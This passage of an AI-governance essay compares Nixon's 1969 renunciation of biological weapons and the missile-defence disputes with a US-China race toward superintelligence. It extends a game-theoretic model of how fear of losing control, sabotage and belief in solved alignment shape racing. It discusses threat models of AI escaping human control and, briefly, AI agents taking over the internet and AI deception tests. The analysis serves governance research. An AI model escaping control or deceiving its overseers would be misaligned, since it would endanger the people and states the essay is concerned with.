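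Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the weapons, and they did not fight hard for them. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, argued that the weapons were cheap, at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems, and that nobody could verify what the enemy had. He said that being unable to respond if an enemy used germs would be a catastrophe. But he also said that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and that they wanted a minimal research programme directed at defence.

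Kissinger's paper for the meeting gave Nixon four options, from keeping a full arsenal to keeping only defensive research. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs favoured the last. The first argument the paper listed for giving up biological weapons was that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. The second was uncertainty about whether biological weapons could be controlled and whether they worked.

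### Nixon's decision

Nixon chose defensive research. In his written statement, he warned that biological weapons might cause global epidemics and harm the health of future generations. This warning goes further than the staff's complaint about the difficulty of confining effects to a target, because a global epidemic would reach the country that started it. In his White House speech, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon added that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction".

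The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (NSDM 35, 1969) turned this into policy the same day. The United States renounced all biological warfare, including agents meant only to incapacitate, and endorsed the aims of a British draft treaty banning it. Laird was to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. Researchers could continue defensive work such as immunisation, and could study offensive uses if they needed to know what to defend against. The United States kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation but promised not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first.

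This left open the question of toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The American stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. DuBridge thought toxins should count as chemical weapons because they do not replicate as biological agents do. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of making them. Nixon renounced toxins anyway in February 1970, whether made by living organisms or by chemical synthesis.

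### Was uncontrollability the reason?

If officials had mainly feared weapons that spread by themselves, they should have been most willing to give up those. The three kinds of weapon they considered provide a rough test.

| Weapon | Can it multiply after release? | How useful did officials think it was? | What did Nixon decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | Yes | Doubtful, except to the Joint Chiefs | Gave them up |
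| Toxins | No | Limited, and the Joint Chiefs thought only one worth researching | Gave them up |
| Lethal chemicals | No | Useful for deterrence | Kept them for retaliation |

The decisions match the third column better than the second. Nixon gave up toxins, which could not cause an epidemic, and kept nerve agents, one of which had probably just drifted off a test range and killed thousands of animals. But three cases are too few to settle the matter, and the toxin decision may have followed from the earlier decision to give up biological weapons. The Pentagon admitted that it could not yet make toxins without biological processes, so keeping them would have required a facility that looked much like a germ weapons factory.

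Some biological agents were also easier to control than others, so Nixon's warning about global epidemics applied to only some of the weapons he was giving up. The United States still had 220 pounds of anthrax to destroy in 1970, and anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. A cloud of it might drift in the wrong direction, but it would not start a pandemic.

*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that the programme had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort" when Nixon ended it. American scientists had exposed volunteers and caged animals to Q fever in the Utah desert and released harmless substitutes in the New York subway to see how germs would travel. In the 1960s they sprayed live agents over the Pacific, upwind of barges carrying monkeys, and infected animals many miles away. J. H. Rothschild, a retired general who had run the programme,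 claimed in 1964 that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe.

The trials make it hard to believe that the weapons were simply useless. They showed that the weapons could infect monkeys when the wind was right, but no trial could safely test how a disease would spread through a human population, so they don't refute DuBridge's worry about epidemics. They do suggest that the weapons looked useless mainly because the United States had nuclear weapons, which could kill as many people faster and more predictably.

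This points to another motive, keeping an advantage over other countries, which has nothing to do with losing control of one's own weapon. Biological weapons are cheap, and the National Security Council staff thought that virtually any industrial nation could make them. A country with a large nuclear arsenal is worse off if much poorer countries can threaten its cities with such weapons, and worse still if its own scientists show everyone how to make them. American officials therefore had a reason to tell the world that biological weapons were not worth having, whatever the trials had shown.

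Nixon also expected credit for the decision. According to Wampler, he had Kissinger brief the White House staff the next day on this and other achievements, to make the point that Lyndon Johnson could not have managed them. Nixon thought it would give the liberals on his staff "something to think about". DuBridge had recommended plenty of publicity to overcome public cynicism. Wanting credit doesn't show that the stated fear was insincere, since a politician can want credit for something he also thinks is right. But neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, which would be odd if they had thought it would prevent a global plague.

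Uncontrollability seems to have been a genuine reason for the renunciation, but it did not need to be a strong one. The scientists raised it, the staff accepted it, and it was the easiest reason to explain in public. The documents contain little evidence that fear of epidemics would have stopped the same officials from keeping biological weapons if they had thought germs could win a war with the Soviet Union, though it might have led them to look for agents that were easier to control.

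### What the Soviet Union did

In the autumn of 1969, before Nixon's announcement, the Soviet Union proposed banning chemical and biological weapons at the United Nations. In 1972 it joined the United States, Britain and many other countries in signing the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which prohibits possessing biological weapons. Over the next two years it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that secretly developed biological weapons. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and the military had its own facilities as well.

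In April 1979 anthrax escaped from one of the military facilities, in Sverdlovsk, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson later led a team of scientists to the city and showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. In 1992 the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

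Sverdlovsk matters for the shared-fear argument because an accident that endangered Soviet citizens in a large city did not persuade Soviet leaders that the weapons were more dangerous than useful, and the programme continued. The accident may not have been frightening enough. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the outbreak ended by itself, and officials who had just managed to hide one accident could imagine hiding another.

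One explanation for the Soviet programme is that Moscow didn't believe the Americans had stopped. This suspicion had some basis, since a Senate committee found in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of agents and toxins despite Nixon's order, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme, and adds that talk like Rothschild's and NSDM 35's permission to study offensive uses made the renunciation harder to believe. But Biopreparat was already running when the committee held its hearings. The CIA's stock could have helped justify continuing the programme, but it can't explain why the programme began unless Soviet intelligence had learned of the stock earlier.

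American intelligence may also have misled the Soviets on purpose. During these years the FBI and the Army used a double agent to pass Moscow exaggerated claims about American nerve gas research, hoping the Soviets would waste money in response. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that other double agents told Moscow the United States was secretly keeping a biological programme. If he is right, one part of the American government was undermining the renunciation the President had just announced. It is unclear how much this influenced Soviet leaders, who might have gone ahead with their own biological programme anyway.

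The Soviets also seem to have had a different idea of what the weapons were for. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, planned to tell the November meeting that Soviet doctrine treated chemical and biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction, for retaliation in a general nuclear war, but that American knowledge of Soviet intentions was very limited. The American staff considered a weapon that killed populations after a nuclear exchange redundant, but a planner who expected some of the enemy to survive the exchange might see it as a way to kill the survivors.

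Ken Alibek, who was deputy head of Biopreparat before he moved to the United States in 1992, said that Soviet scientists preferred agents for which there was no prevention or cure, and prepared smallpox and plague for use against distant cities. Both diseases are contagious, which Nixon had given as a reason for renouncing germs but which was an advantage for these purposes. An epidemic in America may have seemed a long way from Moscow, and in a war that had already destroyed much of the Soviet Union, the chance that it would eventually spread there might not have mattered much.

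This difference is the most important part of the episode for AI. Soviet scientists knew at least as much about contagion as American ones, but the two governments disagreed about whether the disease would spread back to the country that released it, and whether that would still matter by then. A statement both could sign, that biological weapons are dangerous and hard to control, hid this disagreement. Washington and Beijing could likewise agree that superintelligence might escape control while one of them privately thought that its own system would not, or that the risk would be worth taking in an emergency.

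### How far the comparison goes

The 1969 decision is encouraging in one way, because a state can evidently hold back alone without perfect information. Nixon acted without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the U.S. State Department describes his decision as unilateral. The United States then stayed out of offensive biological warfare even though it knew little about what the Soviets were doing.

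The United States could renounce biological weapons because it gave up little by doing so. Wheeler expected it to answer a Soviet attack with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons, and it would have had to rely mostly on those even if it had kept its biological weapons. A government that stopped building superintelligence could also fall back on its nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether they would protect it against a rival that had continued, because a superintelligence might be able to locate all of its submarines. Soviet biological weapons posed no such threat to American submarines in 1969.

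Biological weapons also didn't promise a decisive advantage, so the winner's advantage W in Roussel and colleagues' model would have been close to zero. At zero, both thresholds fall to −1, so a state holds back, whatever its rival does, as long as it thinks losing control is at all worse than winning safely. We therefore can't infer from the 1969 decision how much fear it would take to restrain a government that expected superintelligence to make it the most powerful state in the world. If anything, the decision to keep chemical weapons is discouraging, because those were the weapons officials thought they might need.

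The military's attitude to AI might also be different. Wheeler hardly defended biological weapons, and if Nixon closed the production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, a later president could reactivate it in only two to three years. If an intelligence recursion is as fast as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a state that falls two or three years behind in AI may not be able to catch up, so its generals would have more reason to object.

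The episode is least informative about threats. Nobody threatened to bomb Fort Detrick, the Army's research centre in Maryland, to make the United States give up its biological weapons, and the United States did not threaten to sabotage Soviet laboratories. Neither the British draft treaty nor the Convention that grew out of it provided for on-site inspections, so there was little chance of catching a Soviet violation in time to threaten a response. A biological weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory, but a large AI data centre is hard to disguise, so a rival that secretly pursued superintelligence might be easier to detect and threaten.

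The Soviet programme fits the shared-fear argument's prediction that a government without the fear will look for ways around a ban. But it doesn't show that threats would have failed, because nobody tried them. The United States could safely be wrong about its rival in 1969, but probably could not with superintelligence. Soviet scientists spent almost two decades making weapons that their government had promised not to have, and the United States was still protected by the nuclear arsenal that had made its own biological weapons seem unnecessary.

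## When one government is afraid and the other is not

Roussel and colleagues' model gives both states the same C. They leave unequal fears to later work and only conjecture that such fears would change what is rational. The calculations below extend their formula to that case and don't come from their paper.

### Facing a rival that isn't afraid

The two states are again equally capable, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, so the cooperation threshold is about 1.6 and the unilateral threshold is about 8.9. One government has C = 1, which is below both thresholds, so it races whatever its rival does. The table shows how it fares against rivals with different levels of fear.

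| Rival's C | What the rival does | Rival's expected utility | Unafraid government's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Races | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 5 | Races | −0.33 | 0.28 |
| 10 | Pauses | −1.04 | 0.57 |

A rival with C = 5 would pause if the other government did too, since a mutual pause is worth 0.50 to it, but it races because the other government will not pause. A rival with C = 10 is afraid enough to pause alone. This concedes the race and doubles the unafraid government's expected utility, while the rival remains in danger from that government's project.

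A moderately frightened government (C = 5) is in a better position to bargain than a very frightened one (C = 10). Even the unafraid government prefers a mutual pause, worth 0.50, to a mutual race, worth 0.28. If each side could see what the other was doing, the unafraid government would do better to pause first when it knew that its rival would copy it. The moderately frightened government would copy it, but the very frightened one would pause in any case, so the unafraid government would gain nothing by pausing too. It can therefore be a mistake for a government to look so frightened that others take its restraint for granted.

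All this assumes that each side knows how frightened the other is. If a government with C = 5 is unsure, it does better to pause when it sees even a one in five chance that its rival will pause. It stops holding back only when it is fairly certain that the other side isn't afraid, so a leader who mocks the danger in public can do damage by convincing the rival of that.

### Why the frightened side might strike early

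Sabotage gives the frightened government another choice. If it has C = 10 and can force its rival to pause, its expected utility rises from −1.04 to 0.50. This gain of 1.54 is larger than the difference in utility between total defeat and safe victory. A government with C = 1 would gain only 0.30 by forcing a racing rival to pause, so the frightened one should be willing to sacrifice or risk about five times as much to do it.

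The frightened government also has reasons to hurry. If Abecassis is right that sabotage usually delays a project without stopping it, the saboteur needs time to try again. Meanwhile the builder improves its defences, and a government that has paused falls behind in the AI it would need to get through them. Rendall and colleagues think that states would be especially likely to risk war if they could see a rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion. But they point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so a frightened government can't rely on seeing the explosion in time and may decide to act before it is sure.

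Taiwan makes this more dangerous. It produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis there becomes a war. Interfering with a rival's chips to slow its AI could look like the start of a conflict over the island.

The unafraid government would probably misunderstand an early strike, because it would ask why a government like itself would do that. In the example, a government with C = 1 gains 0.30 by forcing its rival to pause, about nine-tenths of it from winning more often and the rest from being safer. For the attacker, with C = 10, about four-fifths of the gain comes from being safer. The attacker could truthfully say that it acted to prevent a catastrophe, but its victim would think it wrecked a rival's project to avoid losing. The earlier the strike, the less evidence the attacker can offer that there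 was a catastrophe to prevent.

### What Beijing has put on paper

The example would be most worrying if one government were terrified and the other complacent. Taken at face value, the public record is less clear-cut than that.

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, which leads the Chinese Communist Party, held its first study session on AI since 2018. In the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi Jinping urges the country to "win superiority in the field of AI" and to master high-end chips. He also warns of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calls for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The summary covers neither superintelligence nor what China should do if seeking superiority conflicts with controlling the risks.

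Xi asked for AI to be "controllable", but the word has more than one meaning. In the same summary, he also asked for "autonomously controllable" chips and software, meaning that foreigners can't cut off the supply. Chinese leaders had talked about safe and controllable AI for years, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded from the context that they mainly meant national security and sovereign control. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI, found the session's themes familiar but read it as a strong signal that top leaders were paying more attention to both development and safety.

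China's AI Safety Governance Framework is much more explicit. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, guided the first version in September 2024. According to NDTV's *Explained*, it said nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining resources by itself, copying itself and competing with humans for control. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also reported that the regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks.

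The practical rules address smaller dangers. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. NDTV reports that under the guidelines developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks, alongside others such as data poisoning. The phrase seems to refer more to an agent malfunctioning at work than to a machine taking over the country. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes an official report on agent security that likewise concentrates on data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

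Xi has become more direct. In July 2026 he gave his first keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and said that AI should "always remain under human control", and he repeated this to Trump in November. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that he also used the Shanghai speech to complain about the "overstretching" of national security. Judging by The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*, his public speech in Shenzhen the day before he met Trump was mostly about growth and trade. The United States had tightened its chip controls that week.

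People who went to the Shanghai conference disagree about how much difference Xi's remarks on AI safety made. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo calls the remarks groundbreaking and repeats a safety researcher's joke that he could have written them himself. In the same collection, Alvin Wang Graylin reports that regulators are still concerned mainly with information control. He found that Chinese AI companies treat safety as a matter of compliance and mostly do not make loss of control a priority. He therefore expects proposals based on loss of control to make no progress in Beijing, and thinks cooperation against cyber and biological attacks has better prospects.

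Both could be right, since Triolo is describing the leader and the growing research community while Graylin is describing regulators and companies. Older evidence supports Graylin's view. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that standards issued in the name of AI safety in March 2025 encoded the Party's existing censorship practices. Seventeen Chinese companies have signed safety commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), but a company that signs one can still treat safety as compliance.

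The security services have a different worry. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that foreigners could use AI for disinformation, espionage and cyberattacks, and named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* concludes that political security was his central concern. This is fear of what an adversary could do with AI that works as intended, so it is closer to fear of dominance than to fear of losing control.

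### What Washington has said

In July 2025 Trump published a strategy for American dominance in AI, promising to "remove red tape and onerous regulation". A few days later the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, said that countries had to weigh AI development against its security risks. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reports the two together. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

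Trump's position had hardly changed by September 2026, when several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. He replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report that he thought a smart president was all the restraint AI needed. In November he was more cautious. He still rejected regulation, but according to VOA he told the Shenzhen meeting that the technology had "some bad elements", which he didn't specify, and that "we have to be careful".

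Trump now says "super intelligence" when he means AI of any kind. American officials used the term throughout a briefing on the September summit, and Beijing said it respected the American wording (ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)). So when Trump calls superintelligence "almost completely good", he isn't giving an opinion about machines that far exceed human ability, and he may not have one.

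Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts nine American bodies with some relevant expertise or authority, none of which is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding whether developers may release them. An executive order of June 2026 began a classified evaluation process, but it is voluntary and focuses on cyberattacks. China's agencies are divided too, so even if both leaders were worried, they might struggle to find officials who could act on their concerns.

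Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to Wang's essay by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. VOA quotes her as saying that this "can't wait until 2027". One member's post is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole thinks. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a pending bill that Graylin and colleagues tell readers to watch, responds to the fear of dominance. It would tighten controls on chip exports to China and other countries of concern.

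The American public seems more worried than its president. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for this policy, commissioned the poll. There are few comparable polls of the Chinese public.

The heads of American AI companies are even more worried, and some of them also worry about China. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales (The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026)). The state-run Global Times called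 the essay a "Cold War playbook". The essay alone drew the reaction that a frightened government could expect if it resorted to sabotage.

When China's Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering", it was probably objecting to Amodei's claim that Chinese advantages in AI could threaten American security, because the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, went on to talk about confrontation and unfair competition. Xinhua's *Нагнетание страха лишь помешает эффективному глобальному управлению ИИ* (2026) shows that he had been asked about both that claim and the executives' call for a slowdown. His answer doesn't show that the ministry thinks loss of control is a fantasy. But some reports took it as a dismissal of the dangers of AI, and an American official who read only the headlines might easily do the same.

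Judging by official documents, Beijing takes loss of control more seriously than the White House does. This doesn't mean that C is 10 for China and 1 for America. To estimate C, we would need to know how bad each government thinks losing control would be compared with losing to the other, and neither has published such a comparison. China also publishes plans and principles about many risks without greatly fearing them. A cautious reading is that Beijing formally recognizes the danger, while the US president only mentions it sometimes.

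### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes the story. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

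Chinese policy gives them some support. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the Politburo session argued that Beijing had chosen to spread AI through the economy instead of concentrating resources on a few favoured AGI companies. Graylin reports that Chinese companies think of AGI as something "smart enough to do human work", and as one long-term goal among several. Someone who thinks of AGI this way has no obvious reason to expect that the first country to build it would rule the world.

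The best case against Rendall and colleagues starts with the Politburo session, whose purpose China's English-language press summarised as gaining a "first-mover advantage" (Cao 2025, *Xi urges sound AI advancement*). Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Some of the evidence supporting Rendall and colleagues is also getting old. Graylin reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and expects the state to underwrite its success, which makes it look rather like a favoured AGI company. And by late October 2026 China had introduced AI export controls, although Concordia AI said in its headline about them that they didn't mean the end of openly released models.

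China may also be staying out of the race because it lacks the chips to compete. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that Chinese companies still relied largely on Nvidia chips in other countries to train their most advanced models. A government short of chips might talk about cooperation and spreading useful applications regardless of what it ultimately wanted. Triolo expects China to make more chips and gain more access to foreign ones, so we may soon learn whether the shortage was all that held it back.

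I don't think any of this refutes Rendall and colleagues, who only make a claim about what China appears to be doing so far. "Win superiority" could mean selling more robots and better software, and a company's roadmap isn't a state's decision. But even if China isn't racing, that isn't evidence that it's afraid. If Beijing is holding back because it has too few chips, or because it doesn't expect superintelligence to matter much, it has no particular reason to keep holding back once that changes.

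### Likely, bad or near

Two governments can agree that losing control of AI would be dangerous and still disagree about how likely it is, how bad it would be, or how soon it could happen. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese think tank that belongs to the industry ministry, gave an unusually clear view of all three when it ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT rated loss of control of AGI as very severe but unlikely in the near term, so it gave the risk "medium-low priority" but still recommended long-term monitoring. Three months later CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety tests (AI Safety in China), which suggests that its priorities can change fairly quickly.

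In the model, a disagreement about likelihood can do as much damage as one about severity. Suppose a government agrees with its rival that C is 5 but thinks racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%. If racing is as fast as before, racing alone is worth 0.57 to this government, the same as for the government with C = 1, and it too races whatever its rival does. But evidence can do more to settle a disagreement about likelihood. Tests and accidents may change a government's mind about how often AI escapes control, but no test can show how much worse extinction would be than defeat.

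The disagreement about timing probably damages deterrence most. A government that expects the danger in ten years will think its next project is almost safe. If it puts the risk at 1%, it will pause alongside its rival only if its C is above about 38. A government with C = 10, which would be terrified if it thought the danger had arrived, will carry on racing. It also won't expect an attack, because it sees no reason for one. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely, or not so bad, can at least see which project its rival fears and when the threat applies, but one that thinks the danger is far away may not realise it has crossed a line until the sabotage begins.

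A joint statement could hide this disagreement, as happened with biological weapons. An official who shares CAICT's view might read a declaration about threats to human survival as describing a risk to monitor over the long term, while an executive who shares Amodei's might read it as describing a danger that could arrive next year.

As the technology improves, a government that expects the danger later will see more evidence and might become afraid too. But if a recursion is fast, the evidence could come too late. More hopefully, a government that doesn't expect to start a recursion soon gives up little by promising not to start one. It may be easier to get that promise from Beijing or Washington now than when either believes it is a few months from success.

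The promise would need a definition of when it applied. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a law that would let China's central government suspend the most dangerous AI projects, with strict criteria to prevent abuse of the power. Two countries trying to deter each other would also need such criteria, and they would have to agree on them before either thought the other had met them.

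## If one side believes it has solved alignment

Governments usually change their minds about a danger slowly, but news from a laboratory could change them within a week. Suppose the scientists on an American or Chinese project tell their government that they have solved alignment. If the government believes them, rightly or wrongly, only sabotage can still deter it, and its rivals can no longer hope that it will stop on its own.

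Sabotage is much less likely to deter a government that believes it has solved alignment. In the earlier example, the government set C at 2.5 and thought it had a one in five chance of losing control, so sabotage only had to work 75% of the time to deter it. If its scientists persuade it that the chance is 1%, the value of getting past the saboteurs rises from 0.3 to 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.965. Sabotage then has to work about 91% of the time, roughly the same as for a government with no fear of losing control. Rivals whose sabotage works 80% of the time would have deterred the government before it lowered its estimate but not afterwards, and they might not know that the estimate had changed.

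### True or false, secret or announced

| | The builder keeps its belief secret | The builder announces it |
|---|---|---|
| The belief is true | Rivals rely on a caution that has gone, and may lose without warning | Rivals who accept the claim fear dominance, and rivals who doubt it fear an accident |
| The belief is false | The builder heads for an accident, and no outsider can point out the mistake | Outsiders may find the mistake, or other governments may copy it |

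A government that really has solved alignment has a reason to keep that secret, since the news might invite sabotage. Its rivals would then still expect it to be careful. A moderately frightened rival, like the one with C = 5 in the example of unequal fears, could easily hold back until the other side had won.

The builder's behaviour might reveal the secret. Foreign intelligence agencies would notice the project speeding up but would have to guess why, because a government that has solved alignment looks to them much like one that has become reckless. Both buy more chips and lose interest in negotiating.

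Two governments that both fear losing control of AI might still race if each suspects the other has solved alignment, even if neither has. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that would each like to stop if the other did, but suspect each other of being a "crazy type" that never stops. A company convinced that its own AI was safe would behave like that type. If trust is low, both companies race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they might either stop at once or race until disaster, and both outcomes are stable. An endless race between two rational companies becomes very unlikely only when trust is high. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to the United States and China.

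Suppose instead that the builder announces a genuine solution and keeps racing. Its rival is equally capable, with C = 5, but has only the old, riskier methods. Roussel and colleagues' formula can be extended to this case, though the figures here and in the rest of this discussion are not in their paper. If the rival accepts that the builder's risk has fallen to 1%, pausing is worth 0.14 to it and racing 0.03, so it pauses. If it thinks the builder's risk is still 15%, pausing is worth −0.43 and racing −0.33, so it races.

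If a frightened rival believes the builder has solved alignment, the builder can therefore keep it out of the race, but the rival would still prefer a mutual pause. A pause would be worth 0.50 to the rival, so it would gain 0.36 by forcing the builder to stop, mostly because its own chance of winning would improve. A rival that doubted the claim would gain 0.83. Convincing the rival more than halves its motive for sabotage, and most of the remaining motive is fear of dominance.

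An honest announcement that alignment is solved would sound the same as an overconfident one. Foreign scientists could test the method on existing systems, but nobody can test it on a superintelligence without building one. A sensible rival would probably allow that the claim could be right or wrong, and so would fear both the other side's dominance and an accident.

A false belief that alignment is solved is most dangerous when it is secret. Only a small group can check the work, and its members have careers that depend on it and report to a government that would like them to be right. Rivals have no new reason to intervene, because they don't know that the builder has stopped worrying about losing control.

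If a government announces a false belief that it has solved alignment, critics can find the flaw, but other governments can also adopt the belief. For example, if two equal rivals with C = 5 have both paused, the pause is worth 0.50 to each. Suppose both then adopt the faulty method and conclude that racing carries a risk of only 1%. Racing alone now looks worth 0.77, so both race, and each expects the outcome to be worth about 0.45. If the true risk is still 15%, both racing is worth −0.33 to each.

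### When the perceived risk falls from 15% to 1%

For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, the cooperation threshold, above which a state pauses if its rival does, reduces to

C ≥ 0.5 × (1 − e^(−B)) / r − 1

where r is the risk the state sees in racing and B measures the speed it gains by racing. With B at 1.5, the top of the fraction is about 0.388. Dividing by 0.15 and subtracting 1 gives the familiar threshold of 1.6. Dividing by 0.01 instead gives about 38. A government with C = 3 would have paused alongside its rival before the news. Afterwards it would need a C of about 38.

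This calculation holds B fixed, unlike the model published by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

| Risk the state sees in racing | Threshold if racing is as fast as before | Threshold if speed falls with risk, as published |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 38 | 3.8 |

In the published version, a state that takes a 1% risk against a paused rival wins only about 52% of the time, compared with 82% at a 15% risk. The lower risk makes racing safer, but the state gains little by it. However small the risk gets, the threshold never rises above 4.

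That makes sense for a state that lowers its risk by cutting fewer corners. A state that thinks it has solved alignment can keep cutting the same corners because it no longer thinks they matter. Holding B fixed fits this state better, though it overstates the threshold if the new method takes time to apply. If the method used up half the speed gained by racing, the threshold would be about 25, still far above 1.6.

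Some governments might have a C above 38, especially if they counted the loss of all future generations. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A state that applied this limit to racing would, with B fixed, be acting as if C were about 130,000, and a 99% chance of having solved alignment would fall far short of its standard.

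Fear can even strengthen the case for racing when a government believes it has solved alignment. Suppose a government puts its own risk at 1% but its rival's at 15%, and the rival is already racing. Joining the race raises the government's chance of winning from 18% to 50%, and it thinks the world is safer if it wins instead of the rival. At C = 5, racing is worth 0.10 to it and pausing −0.43. At C = 10, racing is worth −0.31 and pausing −1.04, so racing's advantage over pausing has grown. No amount of fear will make this government pause while its rival races. This is an extreme form of Tan's "saviour premium", and it means that a government can be terrified of uncontrolled superintelligence in general but not of its own.

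### The precedent of missile defence

The closest historical parallel is the attempt to build a shield against nuclear missiles. Although such a shield is defensive, a country with a good one could strike first and intercept whatever missiles its enemy had left, so the enemy would see it as freedom to attack. Similarly, a solution to alignment protects the side that has it from its own AI, and rivals would see this as freedom to build a superintelligence.

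The superpowers dealt with the problem in 1972 by agreeing in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to keep their missile defences very limited. The treaty would be a poor model for alignment, because banning the protective technology would mean banning safety research. States would instead have to limit what they did with a solution to alignment, for example by agreeing not to start an intelligence recursion even if they thought they could control it.

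In 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an impermeable defence proved unfeasible despite heavy investment. Yet the prospect of one disrupted arms control. When Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, they discussed giving up all their nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted SDI research confined to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

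Reagan had offered to share the finished system so that it would threaten nobody. Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take this seriously from a country that wouldn't share oil equipment or even milking machines. His doubt was reasonable, because Reagan was promising something that didn't exist yet on behalf of future presidents, and the United States would have had good reason to break the promise once the shield worked.

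An American promise to share a future solution to alignment would meet the same doubts in Beijing, where officials could point to America's restrictions on chips. But an alignment method would be easier to share than missile defence. It is information, so a government can hand it over immediately and cannot take it back. Sharing it also serves the owner's own interest by helping to prevent an accident in the rival's laboratory. America had no comparable interest in protecting Soviet cities from American missiles. The information America gave the Soviet Union about permissive action links is therefore a more hopeful precedent.

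### Would sharing the method help?

The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), starts from an optimistic scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems. They share it with every relevant company and government, and users can explore whether the systems that people then build are any safer. The post that introduced the app, *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

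Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when each one seems smaller, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, applies the idea to rival states. In its model, states choose whether to deploy a powerful technology before learning how to make it safe. If they are not yet using the riskiest versions, making those versions safer may help less than expected, or even increase the danger, because states start using them.

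The same thing happens in the extended version of Roussel and colleagues' model when two equal rivals with C = 5 receive a method that actually makes racing less risky without slowing it down.

| Risk of racing | What the two states do | Value to each |
|---|---|---|
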